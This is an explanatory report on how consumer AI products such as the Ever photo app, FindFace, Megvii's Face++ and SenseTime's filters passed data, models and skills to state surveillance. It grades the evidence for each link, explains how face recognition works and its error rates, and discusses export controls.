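# How consumer AI products supply data, models and skills to state surveillance

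## What counts as repurposing a consumer application for repression?

Repurposing happens when a state takes data, models, skills or infrastructure that a company first developed for ordinary customers and uses them for surveillance or repression. The best-documented cases come from China, Russia and the United States, and many involve face or voice recognition software.

The photo-storage app Ever shows how such a case can begin. Everalbum, a Californian company, offered it as a place to back up phone pictures. According to the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. In *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, an NBC News investigation, Solon and Farivar (2019) found that the company had also approached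 police forces and the military, promising to "enhance surveillance capabilities". No state agency had bought the technology by then, so Ever in 2019 fell just short of counting as a consumer application repurposed for repression.

### Surveillance, repression and function creep

Surveillance is the broadest term needed to describe these cases. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". By that definition, Ever was doing surveillance as soon as it grouped a user's pictures by face, and so is anyone with a doorbell camera. Scholars of surveillance use a broad definition because they hold that the mere possibility of being watched can make people fearful and lead them to censor themselves, even if no one is arrested. But a definition this broad doesn't distinguish organizing a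 photo album from the work of secret police.

*State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007), a review of the political-science research, describes repression as actual or threatened physical sanctions against people or organisations within a state's territory, meant to penalise the target and deter activities or beliefs that the authorities see as a challenge. This includes uses of state power that violate freedom of speech, assembly or belief, due process, or a person's bodily safety, but not ordinary action against violent crime and theft. Davenport also counts covert and non-violent methods such as spying. These fit the words "physical sanctions" a little awkwardly, but including them makes sense because governments use surveillance to find the people whom the police then punish. A shorter definition that covers most cases is state action that punishes or deters people for their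 politics, religion, ethnicity or peaceful dissent.

It is hard to tell from the technology alone whether a system is used for repression. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on reverse engineering a phone app that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use to send information to a central surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The system flags people who use more electricity than "normal" or who carry a phone registered to somebody else. Most of its criteria mention neither religion nor ethnicity, and it collects data on everyone in the region. The repression lies in how officials use the flags. They have detained some of the people flagged and sent them to political education camps.

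In export law, "dual use" traditionally describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain machine tools. Writers on AI tend to use the term more loosely. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) applies it to models with the potential for both harm and benefit, which includes nearly every capable model. The looser sense is the one that fits consumer products, but it does little to distinguish one product from another because almost all of them qualify.

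Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to uses beyond its first purpose. The AI Now Institute, a research group, gives the example of a system that controls entry to company grounds and that the employer later uses to track attendance or check for face masks. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, usually as a complaint, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper on the concept itself. It defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in a data-processing system's proper function. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but together the steps amount to a change in kind that people would have wanted to debate. People who call something function creep are demanding that debate, which is why the term is pejorative.

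Not all repurposing is function creep, which in Koops's sense is a gradual change in what a single system does. In many of the cases relevant here, the consumer product stays the same, but a copy of the model, or an engineer, moves to a surveillance project.

### What can pass from a product to a state

Anderljung and Hazell list four inputs to an AI system: computing power, algorithmic insights, data and talent. A consumer product can supply a state with much the same things, if trained models are grouped with insights and money with computing power. Some of these transfers leave much more evidence than others.

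Data can serve as training data or as a gallery. Training data are the examples a model learns from, as Ever's photos were. A gallery is a stored set of known faces or voices that someone searches for a match to a new one. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported at the time that users of FindFace, a Russian app from 2016, could photograph a stranger and search a gallery of nearly a billion pictures. The app's makers had designed it for users of VKontakte, the largest Russian social network.

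The difference decides who bears the risk. Whoever runs a gallery can put a name to the people in it. A person whose picture merely helped to train a model doesn't become findable that way; the model gets better at recognising everybody else. The FTC found that Everalbum had not shared users' photos with its business customers, so a customer who wanted to search for someone would have had to bring a gallery of its own. (The users were not the only people in the training data, either. Privacy International's *Cloud Storage App ‘Ever’ Has Been Weaponising Peoples’ Photos* points out that friends and relatives appeared in the pictures without ever having signed up.)

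A face recognition model turns a photo of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two photos of the same person. Software searches by comparing embeddings rather than photos. Verification (1:1) compares one face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Identification (1:N) compares one face with a whole gallery, which police need when looking for an unknown person. Contracts, privacy policies and regulators' files often record transfers of data. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, for instance, lists photos, embeddings and models separately among the things the company had to delete.

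A company can sell or license a trained model, as Everalbum did, with a contract and usually some code. Its researchers can also publish a method that any reader can build on. Kalluri and colleagues traced the use of published research by linking more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among papers with at least one citing patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. *Nature* published a later version of the work, and according to a summary in Nature Asia (2025), the United States and China produce far more papers cited in surveillance patents than other countries do.

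Patent citations are real but limited evidence of repurposing. Kalluri and colleagues identified surveillance patents by searching for indicator words. A citation shows only that an inventor or examiner connected the patent with the paper, not that anybody built the device or that a police force bought it. Many of the papers also come from universities and aren't connected to a consumer product.

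Transfers of skills are less well documented than transfers of data or models. Artem Kukharenko co-founded NtechLab, the company behind FindFace. According to VSquare, an investigative news site, the video that presented FindFace as a revolution in dating also showed him talking about an algorithm for CCTV cameras that would make cities safer. In 2020, as the company's head of research, he described its work on Moscow's public cameras in Biometric Update's *Focus face biometrics work on solving real-world problems, NtechLab Co-founder urges*. Interviews and job titles can show that the same person was involved with both products, but no document records what an engineer learned from the first and used in the second.

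Money and infrastructure come last. BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* describes Megvii, a Beijing face-recognition company, as backed by Alibaba, whose best-known business is online shopping. Company filings record investments like this, but they can't show which product the money paid for. Cloud servers are easier to trace because someone has to rent them out and bill for them.

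### Three grades of evidence

A link between a consumer product and a police system is documented if contracts, code, court records or admissions show it. It is inferred if the circumstances suggest it. It is unsupported if someone alleged it but later withdrew the claim or never substantiated it.

Claims about the same company can have different grades of evidence. Everalbum's use of photos from its Ever app to train its commercial model is documented. The FTC alleged it, and the chief executive, Doug Aley, confirmed to NBC News that the company's dataset of 13 billion photos and videos came from the app's users. NtechLab's move from a dating app to Moscow's cameras is also documented, but the claim that the dating app improved the cameras' software is an inference. It's a reasonable one, since millions of searches by the public are a good test of a search engine, but neither VSquare nor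 Biometric Update offers proof.

The Xinjiang police app is the standard example of an unsupported link. Human Rights Watch's analysis, published on May 2, 2019, originally said the app used Megvii's Face++ face recognition software to check whether a person matched the photo on an identity card. Researchers had found Face++ code in the app, and code is usually strong evidence. Megvii denied any relationship with the police system, and later that month told Human Rights Watch that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch checked again, confirmed that the code was inoperable and corrected the report. The South China Morning Post covered the correction in June. The correction concerned only this app and left open what else Megvii may have sold to Chinese police.

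Even if the code had worked, it would have shown only that Megvii supplied both the police app and many ordinary Chinese apps. A company can build two products side by side, or build the police product first, so a shared supplier does not show that the consumer market made the police system possible. Establishing repurposing requires evidence that something specific, such as photos, a model or a team, moved from one product to the other.

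A missing document is weak evidence that nothing happened. Kalluri and colleagues observe that makers of surveillance technology take extra trouble to hide it, and that research papers often describe the people in their images in language that obscures the connection to surveillance. But a missing document doesn't justify grading a suspicion as a finding. When that happened in the Face++ episode, the company got a public correction, and a well-evidenced report on mass detention was left with an error its critics could cite.

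### Would the state have had it anyway?

In every case, even a documented link leaves open the harder question of whether the state would have had the capability anyway and, if so, how much later.

Governments wanted face search long before consumer photo apps existed, and they had their own collections of photographs. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than 100 face datasets, starts its history in 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe wrote a program to match a suspect's photograph against a book of mugshots. An undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the work, and the computer processed about 40 pictures an hour. In the 1990s the US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology spent $6.5 million on a dataset that grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, all of whom had to sit for photographers. By 2013 the US government was testing commercial systems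 on 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

Police lacked face recognition software that worked outside the photo studio. Early systems failed when the light changed, or when somebody turned their head or put on a scarf. Researchers began to work on the problem in earnest with pictures from the web, starting in 2007 with a set of about 13,000. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace came close to human performance after training on four million images of more than 4,000 people, which the company took from its users' profiles. Street cameras capture people in bad light and at odd angles, so police needed this improvement, and consumer photos helped to bring it about. But neural networks had already made a breakthrough in general image recognition in 2012, and somebody would surely have tried them on faces anyway. The evidence suggests that consumer photos brought the capability forward, but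 nobody has measured by how many years.

The value of a rule that stops a sale depends on how long it keeps the state from getting an equivalent system. The rule would achieve little if the state bought one from another vendor six months later. A ten-year delay would matter much more, above all to the people whom the police would otherwise have detained during that time.

In the debate about releasing AI models, this comparison is used to estimate marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* as the harm that a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. They found too little research to say how large this risk was for models whose parameters anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with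 existing technology. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't settle the question, because users go on modifying a model afterwards. The same holds for a face-recognition model that a customer retrains on its own pictures.

### What sets a control off

Governments that want to prevent repurposing can adopt use-based controls, which regulate a sale by its purpose (the end use) or customer (the end user), whatever the product. The US Commerce Department's Entity List regulates by customer, requiring a licence to export US technology to the organisations it names.

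A capability-based control applies to a product or model because of what it can do, regardless of who buys it. Anderljung and Hazell defend such controls for some AI systems when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the controls can target the dangerous capability specifically. Their main worry is that a restriction may prevent more good use than bad, a balance they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

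A design-purpose test depends on what the developers mainly made the product for, and laws often express it with the words "specially designed". The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) combine this test with the other two. If a product is not on the EU's control list, an exporter who learns that a buyer intends to use it for internal repression must notify the authorities. But this duty covers only products that were designed mainly for covert surveillance and can monitor, extract, collect or analyse data. Face recognition is not automatically covered, because it has many other uses.

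Each kind of rule would have applied differently to Ever. A design-purpose test would not have covered the app, because its makers had built a photo album. It is less clear whether the test would have covered the business product that grew out of the app, because the EU guidelines treat marketing for covert surveillance as a warning sign. A capability threshold might well have covered the model, which scored 99.85% on an industry test of face matching, along with any competitor that did as well. A rule about end users would not have applied in May 2019, because the only customers were private companies.

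## How much did beauty scoring and face filters contribute to police face recognition?

Megvii, the Beijing company behind Face++, has sold software that rates how attractive a face is and software that helps police find people on street cameras. SenseTime, a rival that grew out of a Hong Kong university, has served a similar mix of customers. The products share some technology, but a filter can work without identifying the face, so the overlap does not show that millions of selfies trained police systems to recognise people. Phone unlocking and login checks, which check identity, were much closer to police work than beauty apps were.

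### From a photograph to a name

Face recognition software usually works in five steps. The first, detection, finds the faces in an image and draws a box around each one. The second locates landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Many recognition systems use only five landmarks, but make-up software needs more because it has to follow the exact outline of the lips. Megvii (2020) describes a virtual make-up product that uses a few thousand.

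Next comes alignment. The software rotates, scales and crops the face so that the landmarks always end up in roughly the same place, which removes differences that have nothing to do with who the person is, such as a tilted head. A neural network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, often of 128 or 512 numbers. Finally, the software compares two embeddings, usually by their cosine similarity:

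cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a when pictured as an arrow in space. The similarity is 1 if both arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. The software reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more people.

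A network has to learn to produce embeddings that behave like this. One way to teach it is the triplet loss, which Google researchers used in 2015 for a system called FaceNet. Each training example consists of three photos: an anchor (a), another photo of the same person (p) and a photo of somebody else (n). If f(x) is the embedding of photo x, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

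where α is a safety margin, for instance 0.2. Training changes the network to make L smaller, which pulls the two photos of one person together and pushes the stranger away. If all embeddings have length 1, a squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the loss is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the two photos of the same person have a similarity of 0.70 and the stranger's photo has 0.65. The loss is then 2 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.1, and the network still has something to learn. Once the stranger's similarity has fallen to 0.60, the loss is zero.

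Computing this formula requires knowing which photos show the same person. Unlike recognition, most of what people do with faces on their phones does not require that information.

### What a filter has in common with a police search

To put cat ears on someone's head, an app has to locate the head and measure its tilt many times a second, which requires face detection and facial landmarks. The people who prepare its training data mark points on faces, but they don't need to know who anyone is or have more than one photo of the same person.

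Beauty scoring adds a network that reduces the face to a number, after training on photos that people rated for attractiveness. Face++ offered developers two such scores, each between 0 and 100, estimating how men and how women would rate the face. The network behind a score can have the same general design as a recognition network, and engineers can reuse parts of one in the other. But a beauty model should give two equally attractive strangers the same score, whereas a recognition model has to tell them apart.

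| | Face filter | Beauty score | Phone unlocking | Police search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmarks | Yes, often many | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Alignment | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Embedding that captures identity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with a threshold | No | No | With the owner's face | With a whole gallery |
| Training photos sorted by person | No | No | Yes | Yes |

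A filter company could still end up with the right training data by accident. If someone uploads hundreds of selfies from one account, most will show the same person, so the account number works as a rough identity label. Everalbum had such photos in its users' albums.

Megvii's access to selfies depends on where its software runs. According to its *招股说明书（上会稿）* (2021), the prospectus for a Shanghai stock listing, phone makers get its unlocking software as a kit to build into their devices, while Face++ works mainly through the cloud. Cloud customers send their pictures to Megvii's servers, so Megvii could reuse them, but this doesn't show that it did. Megvii said its make-up product neither collects nor stores personally identifiable data.

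### The same error rate on a phone and in a police station

Even software that does recognise people isn't ready for police work just because it works on a phone. Megvii puts the false match rate of its phone-unlocking software below one in a million. Suppose a system has exactly that rate each time it compares photos of two different people, and that the comparisons are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false match in N comparisons is then

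P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If a photo app compares one face with a user's 500 friends, the chance of a false match is about 0.05%. If a police officer uses the same software and threshold to search a gallery of a million people for someone who isn't in it, the chance is about 63%.

Live cameras increase the number of false matches further. Scanning 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people takes a billion comparisons and produces about 1,000 false alerts, or roughly one for every hundred passers-by. If ten people in the crowd were on the list and the system identified all of them, about 99% of its alerts would still be wrong.

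Real comparisons aren't fully independent, because relatives resemble each other and some systems do worse on some groups of people. But the arithmetic still shows why police need much stricter thresholds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests, counts false positives per search rather than per comparison. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST measures how often a system misses people at a threshold that limits false positives to three in every thousand searches for someone who isn't in the gallery. With 12 million people in the gallery, and again assuming independence, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons, some 4,000 times stricter than one in a million.

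Errors still affect people, partly because investigators may look through a list of the closest candidates rather than wait for a match above a strict threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one of them, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. False watchlist matches also led staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

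### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best systems now make very few mistakes on good photographs. NEC (2026), a Japanese electronics company, reports an error rate of 0.06% in NIST's February 2026 results for searches among still images of 12 million people. Its rate was 0.07% the year before, according to CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing*. A rate of 0.06% means that about six in 10,000 searches for someone who is in the gallery fail at the strict threshold. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. It also cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

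Mugshots are a favourable case for face recognition because the police photographer controls the light and tells the person where to look. A separate NIST test on video is a better guide to how well algorithms recognise people walking past a camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage. Eleven developers, not including Megvii or SenseTime, submitted 31 algorithms for the new round.

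| Scene | People in the gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| News footage of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The number of false positives NIST allowed varies by scene, so the table is better read across than down. News footage remains hard because celebrities often have their heads turned and the gallery photos are no better posed. Distance also remains a limit. In tests with cooperative subjects and long lenses, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air but got much worse from 650 metres.

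Megvii began selling to cities in 2015. The table's column for that year shows that the best software in the test missed about a third of the people who walked through a concourse. Most of the progress that made street cameras useful for face search came after Megvii had entered the police market, so the company's earlier consumer products can't account for all of it.

### Megvii

Three graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Megvii in October 2011. One of their early products was Crows Coming, a phone game that people played by moving their heads in front of the camera. Such a game needs to find and follow a face but not recognise it. A year later, according to the timeline in Megvii's *Leader and Practitioner in AI*, the company launched Face++, a platform that lets outside developers send in pictures for analysis. Meitu, whose app retouches selfies, was an early customer. By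 2018 more than 300,000 developers were using Face++, according to Fortune.

The first product to earn money was neither a game nor a filter. It was FaceID, a service from May 2015 that checks whether people are who they claim to be, for example when they log in to a financial app. According to AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO*, FaceID had 128 customers in 2017 and 1,044 in 2018. By then Megvii's software was also on more than 70% of the Android phones with face recognition that manufacturers made in China. The South China Morning Post's *Why one of China’s largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* describes the company as the world's biggest provider of face checks for unlocking phones, making payments and authenticating bank transactions. (Alipay, the payment app, told the newspaper that it no longer used Face++.)

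Megvii launched a smart camera in October 2015 and its products for cities in November, only six months after FaceID. This timing makes it unlikely that years of profit from beauty apps paid for police technology, and so do the company's accounts. Megvii's revenue grew from 854 million yuan in 2018 to 1.39 billion in 2020, but it spent between 71% and 82% of each year's revenue on research and development alone and made large losses, which investors covered. Some of these investors, such as Alibaba, were consumer companies, but their money came from online shopping and payments, not from filters.

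By 2019 Megvii's city business had overtaken its other businesses. It brought in 73% of revenue in the first half of that year, according to a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing described in The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*. Personal devices brought in 21.8% and logistics about 5%, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Customers outside mainland China accounted for only 4.9% of revenue.

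The category behind the 73% includes traffic management and office buildings, so the figure does not measure police sales. One customer in the Shanghai prospectus is a small city in eastern China that uses cameras to spot 15 kinds of nuisance, such as badly parked cars and shops that spill onto the pavement. The cameras' reports have risen from 20 cases a day to more than 100, and the city has halved the number of inspectors.

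But the prospectus also names public security authorities at every level as the target buyers of Megvii's public-safety product. It gives the example of a police bureau in a densely populated city in eastern China, where the software analyses live video to help short-staffed officers monitor public safety and track suspects. In Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019), an industry expert said that nobody had found Megvii working directly with the police, since it usually sold to integrators, firms that assemble systems for the final customer. The contracts may well work that way, but police use of Megvii's technology is documented.

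The prospectus documents two neural network designs that the consumer and police products share. Face++, FaceID and the city system all use variants of one of them, ResNet, a network for recognising images of any kind. Sun Jian, the head of Megvii's research institute, had helped to invent ResNet at Microsoft in 2015, and anyone could read the paper, so neither set of products got the design from the other.

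The second design, ShuffleNet, is better evidence of a transfer. Megvii presented it in 2017 as a network for phones and other devices with little computing power. The company uses it to recognise fingerprints on phone screens and also lists it among the foundations of its city products. The reuse makes sense because a street camera with a small chip has the same limits as a phone. The transferred technique reduces the computation a network needs, which is as useful for spotting parked cars as for recognising faces.

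Megvii also trains the models for all its products on one in-house platform, Brain++. When engineers improved the platform for phone makers, the police benefited too, and vice versa. The shared platform is documented, but how much the consumer side contributed to it has to be inferred.

There is less evidence that the beauty products themselves contributed. They gave Megvii practice in finding and tracking faces in all kinds of pictures, which police software also has to do, so it is reasonable to infer that they helped. Showing that selfies from Meitu or other apps trained the recognition models in police systems would require evidence that the photos were passed on, which a supply contract between Meitu and Megvii does not provide. In the one case where Megvii describes a beauty product's origins, the technology came from face recognition. The company built its virtual make-up software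 in 2020, five years after its first city products, "using Megvii's leading facial recognition technology".

### SenseTime

SenseTime sold face filters and police surveillance systems at the same time. It supplied phone makers and app developers with effects for selfies and live video, such as smoother skin and virtual stickers. In 2018 Fortune reported that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought its surveillance systems. The company credited its software with more than 800 arrests, over 2,000 identified suspects and nearly 100 solved cases in Guangzhou, a city in southern China where the police had begun using it the year before. These figures are good evidence that the police used the system, but weaker evidence of how well it worked, because they don't include the number of people it flagged by mistake.

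SenseTime's police face recognition probably did not come from its filters. The company began as a research project at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where its co-founder Tang Xiao'ou was a professor of computer vision. In 2014, the year the company started, his group was already publishing face recognition models it had trained on web photos of celebrities. SenseTime had face recognition from the beginning and then sold it, along with simpler face technology, to whoever wanted it.

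Filters may have helped SenseTime less directly, by bringing in revenue and giving engineers experience with cheap cameras and poor light. These effects are plausible but inferred. The documented link is that SenseTime served selfie apps and police forces at the same time, which isn't enough to count as repurposing.

### The Face++ code in the Xinjiang police app

The Xinjiang police app seemed to provide a much more direct link for a few weeks in 2019, until Human Rights Watch found that the app's Face++ code was inoperable. In a correction, the organization concluded that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it examined.

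According to the corrected Human Rights Watch report, the Face++ code was in the app's log-in function. If it had worked, it would presumably have checked the faces of the officials signing in, not those of the residents they were investigating. The app also contains a function for comparing a face with an identity photo, but the corrected report no longer attributes it to Megvii.

Procurement notices and the app itself indicate that a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the central police system, and that another company the group owned at the time developed the app. The app's source code does show the use of one consumer company's technology, a map function from Baidu, best known for its search engine, which plans the shortest route for police cars and officers on foot.

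Human Rights Watch removed Face++ from its recommendations but maintained that the recommendations were relevant to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. That seems right, since the correction removed the evidence for only one link, and Megvii's own prospectus is much stronger evidence of its police business than the app was.

### What the police had to add

A recognition model can match two photos of the same person, but it can't supply a name. For that, the police needed a gallery of photos linked to names. The Chinese state had the material for one, and no selfie app has anything comparable. Every citizen has a national identity card with a photograph. In Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch, the authorities have also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents between the ages of 12 and 65. They store these in searchable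 databases and can link them to a person's identity number.

The state also supplied the cameras. China launched its national surveillance programme, Skynet, in 2005, six years before Megvii existed. Fortune credits Face++ with bringing face recognition to millions of Skynet's cameras. It cites a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily that police had used them to catch about 2,000 suspects since 2016. Even in the city systems Megvii sells, other manufacturers make the cameras and servers.

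Integration was probably the hardest part of building a police system, and little of that work has a counterpart in a beauty app. A useful police system has to collect video from thousands of cameras of different makes, store it, and let an officer search it for a person or a car. Megvii's city software connects devices made by Megvii and other companies, offers more than a hundred algorithms for analysing the footage, and can trace a target's movements from camera to camera.

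Police in Xinjiang use face recognition as only one of several ways to identify people. Human Rights Watch describes checkpoints that identify people by their identity cards, their faces or their phones' unique numbers, which special gates collect without the owners' knowledge. Much of the central system seems to run on simple rules, such as that officers should investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. A police force with these tools could do a great deal of harm without face recognition.

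Chinese police would probably have had face search at about the same time without face filters. The cameras and identity photos existed anyway, and the recognition methods came from published research. Phone unlocking and online identity checks may have mattered more. They required recognizing a particular person, brought Megvii its first revenue and gave it a commercial reason to lower error rates. Without them, the company might have reached the police market later or with a worse product, although a competitor such as SenseTime could have taken its place.

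### The companies' replies and their position since

In 2018, both companies declined to comment when Fortune asked them about police surveillance. According to the magazine, they had presented themselves as suppliers who don't make the rules. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology then at Oxford, replied that merely producing a tool has never worked as an excuse.

Megvii disclosed more when it needed investors. Dai's *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* reported that the company's Hong Kong prospectus of August 2019 included a code of conduct against the misuse of AI and described a new ethics committee that would report to the board. Two years later, Megvii's Shanghai prospectus mentioned the committee but still named the police as target customers.

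In mid-2019, Megvii told reporters it was "not aware of being on any U.S. government list", according to BloombergQuint. That October, the US Commerce Department put Megvii and SenseTime on the Entity List. Megvii never completed the Hong Kong listing. In 2021 it won approval to list in Shanghai instead, hoping to raise 6.02 billion yuan (about $934 million), according to Zhang's *Nod for VIE-structured Chinese AI developer Megvii to list*. It withdrew that application in late 2024. SenseTime went public in Hong Kong in December 2021, and by 2025 it earned most of its revenue from generative AI rather than from cameras or filters.

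## How did people's photo albums come to serve police face search?

Personal photographs have reached police face search through companies that trained recognition models on them and companies that stored them in galleries where police can look for a match. The photo app Ever trained models on personal photographs, although nobody has shown that its technology reached a police force. Clearview AI, an American company, built its gallery by copying pictures from social media, and its customers include US immigration authorities. Russia's FindFace also began with a gallery of social media profiles, but only its maker's software has been shown to have reached Moscow's cameras.

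### Facebook's tags and DeepFace

When Facebook users tagged their friends, they attached names to faces, which is the information a recognition model needs for training. They did this for free, often tagging the same people over many years. From late 2010, the company also suggested tags by comparing the faces in a new photo with those in earlier tagged pictures. Each suggestion a user confirmed could become another labelled example.

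The 2014 paper *DeepFace*, by Taigman, Yang, Ranzato and Wolf, showed how useful such labels were for training face recognition. Facebook's users had supplied more than a thousand training photos for each person. The trained network could tell whether two web photos showed the same person with 97.35% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for human volunteers.

The paper did not include the photos or the trained network. Other developers, including those who sold to police, learned only the method and that it worked, so any effect on police software is an inference. Other researchers reached similar accuracy without private albums. In the same year, the Hong Kong group behind SenseTime scored 97.45% on the same test after training on about 200,000 photos of celebrities.

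### Ever's four training sets

The photo app Ever started in 2013, according to Solon and Farivar, or in 2015, according to the FTC. About 12 million people installed it. Around the end of 2016, its managers began to explore face recognition. They had decided that a free photo app with a few paid extras "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business", as Aley, the chief executive, told Solon and Farivar. The company raised $16 million at the end of 2017, after announcing its new focus. This was more than half of all the investment it had received.

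Paravision, as the business has called itself since 2019, gives a more favourable account. Its leadership wrote when the app closed that users had kept asking for albums sorted by person, and that the engineers built their own model because they found none on the market accurate enough. Aley said in FindBiometrics' *Paravision CEO Doug Aley on NIST, computer vision, and the big market* that other organisations then asked for the technology. The two accounts are compatible, but the first better explains why the company sought police and military customers.

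The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.*, describes how the albums became training data. In February 2017 Everalbum launched a feature called Friends, which grouped a user's pictures by face and let the user add names such as "Jane" or "Mom". The feature ran on publicly available software at first, but the company then built four training sets of its own by running scripts over users' albums. The scripts kept faces that were sharp and large enough, and only those of people tagged in a minimum number of pictures, so users had already sorted the faces by person.

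| Training set | Users left out | What the company did with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Nobody on grounds of location | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Residents of the US and the EU | Discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Submitted it to NIST for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not agreed to face recognition | Used it in Ever and in Paravision's product |

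The three states in the third row all had laws on biometric data. Elsewhere in the United States, users' faces went into that set by default.

The training sets used only a small part of the 13 billion photos and videos that users had stored, and the set behind Paravision's product took faces only from users who had agreed to face recognition. About 300,000 people had answered the app's pop-up question by the time of the complaint, and roughly a quarter said no. But the question was only about making albums "of you and your friends". It did not mention the business product, as Solon and Farivar pointed out, and nobody asked the friends. The FTC didn't specify which model went to earlier customers such as SoftBank Robotics, which had signed a deal by 2018.

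The company offered police software that could identify faces in body-camera recordings and live video. Biometric Update, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Ever announces shutdown a year after spinning off face biometrics into Paravision* (2020) that the company had early military clients. This conflicts with Solon and Farivar's finding that no state agency had signed up by May 2019. Biometric Update amended the article to clarify that Paravision had not sold face recognition to law enforcement and had said it would not.

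The closest thing to a documented transfer to the state involves the military. Paravision (2022) dates its first US Air Force award to May 2020, for a system to control access to the buildings and computers of Kessel Run, a software unit. The company's model at the time had been developed with Ever photos, and it did not release a replacement made without them until that September. The Air Force may therefore have started with software developed partly from family albums, but this is an inference from the dates. Checking whether staff may enter a building is also very different from repression.

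Paravision has since softened its position on police work. Under its *AI Principles in Practice*, the company accepts law enforcement, defence and intelligence customers in the United States, its close allies and other democracies, provided it believes that sufficient laws or processes govern the use. It requires a person to review a match before anyone acts on it, and says it has turned down many deals. Kimery (2026), in *US State Department awards Paravision up to $6.5M for digital identity assurance*, reports a new government contract, but the records do not specify the products, so a link from Ever's albums to police remains unsupported.

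### Flickr albums and a list of a million names

Everalbum's training sets were private. University researchers and Microsoft published theirs, so that anybody could download them.

The faces in the MegaFace dataset came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that encouraged users to publish under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse on certain conditions. In 2014, researchers from Yahoo and several other institutions released a collection of 99.2 million Flickr photos, and in 2015 a team at the University of Washington began extracting the faces. According to *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021), the resulting dataset contained 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, from the albums of 48,383 users. The licences prohibited commercial use of 69% of the photos and required credit to the photographer for all of them, but the dataset did not give that credit.

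Harvey lists Amazon, Google, SenseTime, Tencent and NtechLab among the companies that used it. He also found download requests from Europol, the Turkish police, a Danish police team and Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of Clearview AI. A request shows interest, but not what the person did with the files.

Developers used MegaFace to test software as well as to train it, so a company confirmed to have used it may have done either or both. In the test, software has to find a person among as many as a million strangers, and companies advertise good results. NtechLab finished ahead of Google in 2015, a few months before it launched FindFace. Strangers' holiday pictures therefore helped to build NtechLab's reputation, but it is less clear whether they were also used to train its software.

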